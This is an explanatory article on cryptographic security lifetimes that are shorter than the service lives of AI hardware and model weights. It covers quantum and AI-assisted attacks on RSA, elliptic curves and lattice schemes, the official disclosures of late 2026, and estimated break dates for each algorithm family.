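# Security lifetimes shorter than the lifetimes of the AI systems they protect

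## What a security lifetime is and how protection ends

The *security lifetime* of a cryptographic protection runs from when it is put in place until it can no longer be relied on, which may happen while the system it protects is still in use. For example, a factory robot might enter service in 2027 and be expected to run until 2042. Its maker sends it software updates, including new versions of the vision model that guides its arm, and signs each one with a secret key. During manufacture, the maker wrote the matching public key into a part of the main chip that nobody can rewrite. The robot installs any update whose signature fits that key. If someone learns in 2036 how to forge these signatures, the robot will have six years of service left and no way to tell its maker's software from an attacker's.

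The robot then stays in use longer than the key it depends on stays secure, so its *service life* exceeds the key's security lifetime. Governments have begun to warn buyers about this. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified and military networks, urged the operators of those networks to replace their older cryptography faster. Robinson reported in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* (2026) that the agency singled out the trusted keys inside hardware and the signatures on firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a device. Both can be hard or impossible to change once the buyer has the equipment. The agency said that buying equipment without newer cryptography could mean "costly hardware replacement" later (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

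The same mismatch can arise when no machine is involved. A company that trains a large AI model stores the numbers the model learned, called weights, in a file, and anyone who obtains a readable copy can run the model. The weights therefore have a *secrecy period*, which is how long they must stay secret after the company encrypts them. If the secrecy period is ten years and the encryption holds for only eight, the weights are not protected for the last two.

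### The building blocks

*Symmetric encryption* uses the same key to scramble data and to restore it. The standard algorithm is AES, and AES-256 uses a 256-bit key. An AI company can store its weights encrypted, so that a thief who copies the disk but not the key cannot use them.

Two computers need the same key before they can use AES to communicate, and they may never have been in contact before. They can establish that key through *public-key exchange*. In the usual form, each computer sends the other a value that anyone may see and keeps a related value private. Each then combines its private value with the value it received to produce the same key, which an eavesdropper has no practical way to compute. Most exchanges today use elliptic curves and some older systems use RSA, the two main families of public-key algorithm. This kind of exchange happens first whenever one data centre sends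 weights to another or a user opens a chatbot in a browser.

A *digital signature* also needs a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key to compute a value that fits only one message, and anyone with the public key can check that the message came from the holder of the private key and hasn't been altered since. The robot's updates depend on digital signatures, and developers can also use them to sign published models.

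A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a fingerprint. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two properties of a good hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, or two inputs that produce the same output. With SHA-256, a member of the widely used SHA-2 family, a 500-gigabyte weight file has a 32-byte fingerprint, which the developer signs.

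A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. A trusted party, the certification authority, signs it and gives it an end date. When a hospital's software sends a scan to a diagnostic model on a remote server, it uses the server's certificate to check that it has reached the right server.

Someone signs the authority's own certificate in turn, and this chain of signatures ends at the *root of trust*, the key or hardware that a device trusts without further proof and uses to check everything else. In the robot, this is the public key in the main chip. Some processors that run large models have a built-in secret key for a related purpose. The chip can use it to sign an *attestation*, a statement about what software it is running, which a company can check before releasing its weights to someone else's data centre.

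### Which of these a quantum computer threatens

RSA is safe only as long as nobody can find the prime factors of a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. No known method solves either problem quickly on an ordinary computer at the sizes now in use. Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, would solve both on a large enough quantum computer. Whoever ran it could compute a private key from the public one, which would break both key exchange and signatures based on RSA or elliptic curves. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer of that size, and estimates of when somebody will differ widely.

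AES-256 and SHA-2 are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best general quantum attack on AES-256 cuts the search from 2^256 possible keys to about 2^128 steps, which is still far too many to carry out. Moody and colleagues do not expect the move to quantum-resistant algorithms to require replacing AES or the current hash standards, apart from a few older settings with a low security level.

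That helps only if the AES key is also exchanged securely. Suppose an eavesdropper records a transfer of weights between two data centres, including the initial key exchange. With a quantum computer, the eavesdropper can break the elliptic-curve exchange and recover the AES key without attacking AES itself. A supplier's assurance that it uses "AES-256 encryption" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how the two ends came to share the key.

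### Five ways protection ends

In many products, protection will fail for some other reason before a quantum computer breaks it. Of the five endings described below, only expiry and the end of updates usually have a date known in advance.

**Scheduled expiry.** A certificate is issued with an end date. Standards bodies also set dates for whole algorithms. The final edition of NIST's transition report, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. In NIST's vocabulary, people may keep using a "deprecated" algorithm but accept some risk, while they may no longer use a "disallowed" one to protect anything new. Expiry does not undo earlier protection, so data encrypted last year is no easier to read the day after the certificate lapses. The usual harm is an interruption, such as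 a robot that can no longer fetch its updates because nobody renewed the update server's certificate.

**A better attack on the algorithm** may come from new mathematics, faster machines or both, and nobody can predict when. The public may not hear of it, since an attacker who can read other people's traffic has good reason to keep quiet. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. According to Robinson, the offices named no algorithm and judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Specialists whom Geller interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. An operator who reads an announcement like the government's learns that some protection may end sooner than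 expected, but not which protection or how much sooner. A practical attack exposes every recorded message that relied on the broken algorithm, however old, and makes old signatures indistinguishable from new forgeries.

**A leaked key** ends protection even when the algorithm is sound. The key may get out through a break-in, a dishonest employee or a misplaced backup. The date of a leak can't be known beforehand and often stays unclear afterwards, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place. How far back the damage reaches depends on what the key was for. A key used to encrypt stored model weights opens every copy ever encrypted with it, including one stolen years earlier. Network connections are usually less exposed. Modern protocols use a fresh key for each exchange and keep the long-term key only for proving identity, so a leak of the long-term key does not expose earlier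 sessions. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. It does not help against a better attack on the exchange itself, since the attacker can then work out each fresh key from a recording. A stolen signing key lets the thief sign new software at will. It also throws doubt on older signatures, unless an independent record shows that they existed before the theft.

**The end of updates.** Makers generally publish how long they will support a product, so this date is usually known, though a bankrupt maker can stop without warning. Nothing breaks that day, and nothing from before it is compromised, but the maker stops issuing the releases that could fix a newly found flaw, a leaked key or an ageing algorithm where the hardware allowed it. Any such problem is then permanent. If the robot's maker ends support in 2035, the robot spends seven of its 15 years without updates.

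**Some hardware flaws are impossible to patch.** The first instructions a chip runs at startup often sit in memory that the factory writes once. This stops an attacker from rewriting them, but it also means that a mistake there lasts as long as the chip. Nobody can predict when such a flaw will be discovered, and the damage can reach back a long way because every unit has had the flaw since it was made. If the flaw lets an attacker extract an AI processor's secret key, the attacker can read anything that was encrypted to that key. The chip's past attestations also lose their value, because nobody can rule out that someone else found the flaw before it became public. The owner can isolate or replace the device.

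### Why secrets and signatures run on different clocks

Encryption and signatures fail in different ways once an algorithm is broken, so they have different replacement deadlines. The NSA's October 2026 explainer, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, calls the threat to encryption "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and the threat to signatures "Trust Now, Forge Later".

*Harvest now, decrypt later* means storing encrypted data today to read it once someone can break the encryption. The practice is older than quantum computing. American intelligence recorded encrypted Soviet messages during and after the Second World War and read many of them only years later. The NSA now warns that adversaries are already collecting data this way, according to Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* (2026).

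The owner of data cannot protect a copy that someone else has already recorded. Suppose a company sends its model weights between data centres in 2027 using an elliptic-curve key exchange, and the weights need to stay secret until 2037. The company switches to a quantum-resistant exchange in 2029, and in 2034 somebody builds a quantum computer that breaks elliptic curves. Everything the company sent after the switch is safe, but anyone who recorded the 2027 transfer can now read the weights, three years too early. Re-encrypting the company's own copy in 2029 would not have changed the attacker's copy. Whether a secret stays protected therefore depends on the encryption used when it was sent. If a company waits to switch until it hears of a working quantum computer, it will be too late to protect anything it has already sent that still needs to stay secret.

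*Later forgery*, the second of the NSA's two threats, means making false signatures that old verifiers accept, once someone can break the signature algorithm. Encryption Consulting, a firm that sells cryptographic services, describes an attacker who collects public keys and signatures now and waits until a quantum computer can derive the private keys. Collecting early matters less for forgery than for decrypting data, because public keys are public by design and most will still be available when such a computer exists.

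For most signatures, an organisation can withdraw the old algorithm at any time before it is broken, even shortly before, without losing protection. Moody and colleagues point out that a system for proving identity stays secure as long as its algorithms and keys are secure at the moment of the check. If a server proved its identity to a browser in 2027, someone who can forge its signature in 2036 cannot impersonate it in that connection, which closed long before.

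This holds only if the organisation can update every verifier, meaning every device or program that checks the signatures. The maker of the factory robot could adopt a new algorithm in 2030 and sign all its software with it. The robot would still accept the old signatures, because the key for checking them is in memory that nobody can change. In 2036 the forger would use the old algorithm, even though the maker had stopped using it. Moody and colleagues advise designing such devices to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if there is a risk that they will still be in use when quantum computers arrive.

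Signatures that people check long after the signing fall somewhere in between. An auditor in 2040 might want to establish who produced a model that its developer signed in 2027. If someone has broken the algorithm by then, the signature alone can't prove who produced the model. The developer could have prevented this by signing the file again with a stronger algorithm while the old signature was still reliable, but nothing can make a leaked secret confidential again.

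The industry has so far migrated key exchange before signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that key exchange is more urgent because of the threat of later decryption. That order is right for web traffic, where browsers and servers update every few weeks, but a machine with a fixed key needs its signature scheme settled first. The scheme has to be right on the day of manufacture, whereas an ordinary update can usually change how the machine encrypts its connections.

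### What the replacements do

*Post-quantum cryptography* consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It addresses the risk of a better attack on the algorithm, but does not help with a leaked key, the end of updates or a faulty chip. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

Two computers use ML-KEM to agree on a shared key, in place of older public-key methods, and AES then encrypts the data as before. ML-KEM is already widely used. Ryan lists Chrome, Safari, the messaging services Signal and iMessage, and OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, has spread more slowly, though some organisations have begun to sign software and certificates with it. Products are available for both, and Regenscheid (2026) reported that the official testing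 programme had validated 91 implementations of ML-KEM and 81 of ML-DSA by March 2026.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on the same kind of mathematical problem, structured lattices, so a single advance could weaken both. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased versions of its Claude models, that attacks the underlying problem faster than any earlier method once the problem is large enough. The standards use much smaller sizes, for which the new method needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far beyond practical reach, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of cryptographers. CIRG expects others to improve the method soon and cannot yet tell whether the improvements will matter in practice. It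 still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. Anthropic draws the same practical conclusion, though it says it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, as Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*. These findings do not end the security lifetime of ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but they make it harder to estimate, which matters more for a key that must last 15 years than for one that can be changed next month.

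*Hash-based signatures* don't use lattices. Their security depends only on a hash function, the component that quantum computers threaten least. SLH-DSA, the third of NIST's 2024 standards, is the version for general use. Its signatures take up roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, produce smaller signatures, but their private key is a large stock of keys that can each be used only once. The signer must track which keys have been used, because using one twice lets an attacker forge signatures. Moody and colleagues therefore advise against these schemes for general use. A robot maker that signs a few releases a year on one closely guarded machine can keep such a record. The larger SLH-DSA signatures would also hardly matter to that maker if its updates contain a whole vision model. In April 2026, NIST published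 a draft with further versions of SLH-DSA for signers who need only a limited number of signatures.

A *hybrid* uses two algorithms of different kinds together, so that an attacker has to break both. In a hybrid key exchange, the two computers run, for example, an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM side by side and mix both results into one key. With signatures, the signer attaches two, and the verifier must require both to be valid. If it accepts either one, the protection is only as strong as the weaker algorithm. Hybrids add complexity, and Moody and colleagues expect most of them to be temporary, with a second migration to follow. CIRG still encourages them, provided the two algorithms rest on different mathematics.

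What a hybrid scheme protects against depends on which algorithms it combines. Adding elliptic curves to ML-KEM guards against an unexpected weakness in ML-KEM, but only until a quantum computer can break elliptic curves. From then on, only ML-KEM protects the traffic, including any that attackers recorded earlier. Combining ML-DSA with a hash-based signature would leave one secure signature even if quantum computers arrived and structured lattices were also broken. For a public key that has to stay in a chip until 2042, this is more useful than a combination with elliptic curves.

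## Estimating how long today's cryptography and its replacements will last

The public key in the factory robot's chip has to stay secure until 2042, but nobody can predict the year an attack on its algorithm will succeed. The maker can still estimate a range of plausible years from how long earlier algorithms lasted, how much computation known attacks require, how fast quantum computing is advancing and, since the summer of 2026, what AI models have found.

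### How earlier algorithms ended

Much of the web once relied on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 and on RSA with 1024-bit keys. All three have since disappeared from ordinary web certificates.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 | 1024-bit RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1992 | 1995 | Mid-1990s |
| First serious weakness | 1996 | 2005 | 2003 |
| Practical break | 2004 | 2017 | None made public |
| Browsers stop accepting it | 2011 to 2014 | 2017 | About 2014 |

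In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a flaw in MD5's central component. Eight years later a team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced an MD5 collision, two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Wang and two colleagues published the first serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, but it needed so much computation that nobody completed a collision until 2017. Users therefore had eight years of warning for MD5 and twelve for SHA-1.

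The warning about 1024-bit RSA came in 2003, when Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer estimated that a specialized machine costing about $10 million could factor one such key in a year. Browser makers and certification authorities phased out 1024-bit keys about a decade later, before anyone had publicly factored one.

The software industry handled MD5 less well. In 2012, eight years after Wang's team had shown that MD5 collisions were practical, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that spread through fake Windows updates. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate. The cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forgery and found that it used a variant of the attack that no one had published. Because attackers can be ahead of published research, each date in the table is only the latest possible date for that break.

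An algorithm can remain secure for some uses after a practical break. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches an MD5 fingerprint an honest developer computed years ago. Collisions are dangerous when an attacker can influence what somebody else signs, as Flame's makers did. An estimate therefore has to state both the algorithm and its use.

These histories also make cryptography look more predictable than it is, because they cover only algorithms that survived long enough to become popular. SIKE, a key-exchange candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, had passed several years of review. In 2022 two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer, with no warning for anyone who had put it into a product.

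### What it now costs to factor an RSA key

Researchers measure progress in breaking RSA by factoring a set of challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored the 862-bit RSA-260 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) published *RSA-896*, which gives the factors of an 896-bit number. He found them with Anthropic's Claude.

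Neither record needed new mathematics. Both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to 30 GPUs running for a year (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

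By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. At Weis's rate, factoring it would take roughly 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 similar GPUs could finish in about a month if the work divided evenly among them, though that assumption is optimistic. Weis concluded that many organisations with large GPU fleets can now attack 1024-bit keys.

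In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, further reduced the resources needed to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA and to factor such keys in bulk, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure. A machine that still trusts a 1024-bit key is therefore no longer protected against any attacker with a data centre, even though nobody has published a factored key of that size.

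By the same formula, a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit key, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records. Factoring a 2048-bit key would therefore take around a trillion GPU-years. Better software and more processors cannot make up that difference in any useful time, so 2048-bit RSA will last until somebody finds a much better factoring method or builds a large quantum computer.

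### How large a quantum computer would have to be

The physical *qubits* in a quantum computer make errors far too often for a long calculation, so engineers plan to combine hundreds or thousands of them into each reliable *logical qubit*. Any estimate for breaking RSA therefore depends on how many logical qubits the calculation needs, how many physical qubits make up each one, and how many steps the calculation takes.

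Estimates of how many physical qubits it would take to break 2048-bit RSA have fallen since 2012, when the usual figure was a billion. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) cut that by a factor of 50. Gidney (2025) reduced it to under a million with the same assumptions about the hardware, so the whole saving came from better algorithms and error correction. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster and colleagues, 2026) lowered it further with a more compact form of error correction, but this needs connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build.

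Elliptic curves are an easier target for quantum computers than RSA because their keys are much shorter. Babbush and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated the computing resources needed to break a 256-bit curve on Google's type of hardware. They withheld the attack's design but published a cryptographic proof that it exists, which others can check. Cain and colleagues (2026) made an estimate for computers that use individual atoms as qubits, which need fewer qubits but run more slowly.

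| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | 2048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney (2025) | 2048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues (2026) | 2048-bit RSA | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Babbush and colleagues (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | Days |

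Hardware is still well short of even the lowest qubit counts in the table. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Google used it to show that a logical qubit becomes more reliable as engineers add physical qubits to it, and all the estimates in the table depend on this. In 2025 physicists at the California Institute of Technology held 6,100 atoms in a single array, but did not run an algorithm on them. A machine that attacks RSA would also have to keep its errors under control for hours or weeks.

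Specialists disagree about how soon anyone will manage this. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks a panel of them how likely anyone is to build a computer that can break 2048-bit RSA within a day. In the 2024 edition, the average answer was between 5% and 14% within five years and between 19% and 34% within ten, depending on how one interprets the ranges offered to respondents. The panel answered before the 2025 and 2026 estimates appeared, so its figures are probably somewhat low now.

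Some cryptographers think the quantum threat is exaggerated. In a partly satirical paper, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) examined claimed records for quantum factoring and found that experimenters had often chosen numbers whose factors are easy to guess, or had done most of the work on an ordinary computer first. They matched the records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog trained to bark, and proposed that future experiments factor randomly chosen numbers without such help. *Is RSA broken?* gives the usual figure of 21 as the current record for Shor's algorithm, but even in that experiment, the researchers used knowledge of the answer to simplify the circuit.

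Quantum researchers mostly accept this criticism of the records but reject the conclusion that nothing is happening. Factoring even a small number without shortcuts takes many more reliable operations than current machines can perform, so the record can stay near zero while error correction improves. Once logical qubits work well, factoring larger numbers mainly requires building more of these qubits. On this view, the error rates and number of logical qubits are better signs of progress than the size of the number factored. The argument is convincing about what to measure, but it does not establish when large numbers will be factored. Engineers could still find that errors become harder to control in machines a thousand times larger.

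A planner can act without settling this dispute. If there is a one-in-ten chance that RSA fails by 2030, a company with data that must stay secret until 2040 has reason to act, even if it thinks the sceptics are probably right. In December 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the possibility that such computers "may never turn up" was no excuse for missing the migration deadlines (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

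### What AI models found by the summer of 2026

Estimates of quantum hardware don't account for better attacks that run on ordinary computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) showed that AI models can find such attacks. It covers two main results from Claude Mythos Preview. The model had previously found many programming errors in cryptographic software, but the new weaknesses were in the algorithms themselves.

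The more serious finding concerned HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. HAWK had already survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found and checked an improved attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped it organise its work.

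For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from an estimated 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic published code that carries out the attack. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they have lost about half their effective key length. Restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, and small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). The attack does not apply to ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

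The model's other main result concerned AES, which has had far more scrutiny. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles data in ten rounds, and AES-256 uses 14. Cryptographers study shortened versions to see how much security margin the full one has. The model made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but nobody extended the attack to an eighth. The attacker would still have to get the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 chosen blocks of data, far more than all the world's storage could hold.

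Other findings in the same research varied just as widely. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, required about 2^86 steps, while the model's version ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. The improvements against SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20 were less than tenfold. AI models made large gains against algorithms that few people had studied closely and small ones against those that cryptographers had attacked for decades. Planners should therefore give more weight than before to how long and how hard experts have tried to break an algorithm, and should be wary of unusual ones chosen because they are fast or compact.

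Checking such results now takes longer than finding them. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. During a check that long, an operator might hear of a weakness that nobody can yet confirm or rule out.

In October, Birch concluded that AI had made progress on breaking cryptography but not where it mattered most, a judgement that held for less than two months.

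### Why a result about growth matters for keys that are safe today

The quantum algorithm in Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November attacks some structured lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means that its running time rises faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. Cryptographers had believed that the time needed to attack structured lattices rises exponentially, so that a moderate increase in size would make an attack infeasible. The algorithm does not endanger any ML-KEM or ML-DSA key now in use.

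To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the older attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and the newer one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,136 |

At a lattice size of 256, the newer attack is far worse than the older one, and an attacker would ignore it. It becomes the better attack somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192. Beyond that range, the defender gains much less from making the lattice bigger.

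The real standards are at the top of such a table. CIRG found that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The standards also grow differently from the example. Every version uses building blocks of size 256, and the stronger versions use more of them. The attack's advantage appears when the blocks get larger, whereas adding more blocks increases the number of operations it needs.

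The result can still lower confidence in keys that have to last for decades. Structured lattices are popular because their regular structure makes keys small and calculations fast. Until now the most practical attacks had essentially ignored that structure, as Ryan explains, and designers assumed that structured lattices were as hard to break as irregular ones of similar size. The new algorithm shows that a quantum computer can exploit the structure, at least in very large lattices. Other researchers can now improve the algorithm and may reduce the computation it needs at size 256. Similarly, an impractical attack on SHA-1 in 2005 led to a real collision after 12 years of work. Many other theoretical attacks have never become practical, so the new algorithm raises the risk of a break without making one likely.

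Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, is more hopeful. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* argues that the papers should increase trust in the new standards, because they show that AI laboratories are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best attack the laboratories have found. That is fair evidence that the standards will hold for the next few years, but weaker evidence about 2042, because the models used to search for attacks are improving quickly.

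Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on *unstructured* lattices, which lack the regular pattern, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured systems, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security against quantum computers. However, unstructured systems need larger keys. The smallest public key in FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative to ML-KEM, is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM. That could slow a busy website but would hardly affect a company that moves weight files of several hundred gigabytes.

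Researchers have also constructed attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. The attacks build on OpenAI's October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. They run in what CIRG calls "slightly subexponential" time, which again describes only how running time grows with problem size. CIRG did not count them as a reason to delay adopting the new standards, but two different lines of attack on structured lattices have now opened within a few weeks.

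### What governments and AI companies have disclosed

The details of the discoveries behind the US government's warning of 2 December remain secret. Three official statements describe or respond to them. The White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued the original joint statement. NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account on 5 December.

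| Authors | What they stated | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| ONCD, NSA, and CISA | US AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. The threat is not "immediate and widespread". | The algorithms and key sizes, the cost of an attack, and whether it needs a quantum computer |
| NIST | It assessed the research that Anthropic reported and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Organisations should migrate faster. | Any affected algorithm, and any clear reference to the secret findings |
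| Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The public faces no immediate threat. | The algorithms, the methods, the exact dates of discovery, the cost of an attack, and whether it needs a quantum computer |

Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's expression of confidence appears to refer only to the published lattice work. NIST also announced that it was reviewing how long the older standards will remain adequate and would soon bring forward its dates for retiring them. Anthropic and OpenAI later addressed part of what NIST had left out by ruling out any effect on the post-quantum standards, but they published nothing that outsiders could check, unlike Google's researchers with their elliptic-curve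 estimate.

Britain has partly confirmed this. Martin reported that Whitehouse told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse would not say whether it involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

That should reassure bank customers more than AI developers, because the weights of a leading model are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, which can afford attacks that criminals cannot. Even if there is "no immediate threat to the public", a small number of very valuable secrets could be at risk. Valsorda similarly takes the phrase "immediate and widespread" to allow for an attack that already works but costs so much that few organisations could run it.

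Experts have tried to infer which algorithms are affected from guidance the NSA published the same day. The agency told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, and its examples include most elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He noticed that the NSA had not listed RSA, and that it now accepted a common hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit curve, against its earlier advice. This change suggested to him that the agency was in a hurry.

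In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026), a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, cautions against reading the list this way. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so a curve's absence does not mean that the agency considers it insecure. Most of the examples had been missing from its lists for years. The list would look much the same if nobody had discovered anything, so it is weak evidence about the secret findings.

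Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, takes a position between the two. He first inferred a weakness in elliptic curves from the guidance, and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, was broken. He warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in a real system. He knew no details and thought the panic was unwarranted.

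The public argument has been wider than this technical one. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. According to Soghoian, he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, replied that people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world" and said ordinary users mainly needed to keep their software up to date.

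| Alarmed readings | Calm readings |
|---|---|
| Valsorda: 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker | Garrett: a curve's absence from the NSA's list does not show that it is insecure |
| Prince: assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected | Joyce: a strategic priority, and people are over-reading the advisories |
| Schneier: a source says P-256 is "broken" in the cryptographer's sense | Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy: better algorithms already exist, so update software |

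Despite their difference in tone, the experts in both columns can accept that a weakness exists and that post-quantum algorithms are the remedy. They disagree about which older algorithms are affected and how soon it will matter, and the public evidence cannot settle either question. As of 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had revealed whether the discoveries break any standard outright or only weaken it, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

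Secrecy about weaknesses probably won't last as long as the equipment now in use. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may well do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Warnings may also become rarer. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work with AI and limit what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such rules might slow attackers, but they could also mean that a machine's operator hears about a weakness later than the intelligence services do.

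### A range of dates for each family

The evidence is too mixed to give a single year when RSA or ML-DSA will stop being secure, so the table below gives an early and a late date for each family of algorithms. The early date is when the chance that somebody can break the algorithm in practice reaches about one in ten, and the late date is when that chance passes one in two. Both dates are rough judgements, and an organisation with better information should use its own.

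| Family | Early date | Late date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-bit RSA | Already past | Already past | Large GPU fleets can probably factor a key. AI-assisted work lowered the cost twice in 2026. |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Now | 2035 | They need the smallest quantum computer, and the undisclosed findings may affect them. |
| RSA of 2048 bits or more, P-384 | 2030 | 2040 | Ordinary factoring is far out of reach, but quantum estimates keep falling. Nobody has publicly ruled out an effect of the undisclosed findings. |
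| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | 2035 | After 2060 | Known attacks are hopeless at the standard sizes, but two new lines of attack opened in late 2026. |
| AES-256, SHA-2 and hash-based signatures | After 2050 | None in sight | Decades of study and intensive AI searches have produced only small gains, and quantum computers help little. |

The early date for ML-KEM and ML-DSA illustrates how to reach such a figure. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone has a large quantum computer by 2035, and a 15% chance that researchers have by then made the lattice attack practical for it. Multiplying these gives 6%. Adding 4% for an unexpected attack that runs on ordinary computers, like the one that broke SIKE, brings the total to about 10%. Someone who thinks the lattice attack has a 30% chance of becoming practical would get 16% and should choose an earlier date. Writing down the assumptions lets colleagues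 dispute a particular number and makes the date easy to revise when an assumption changes.

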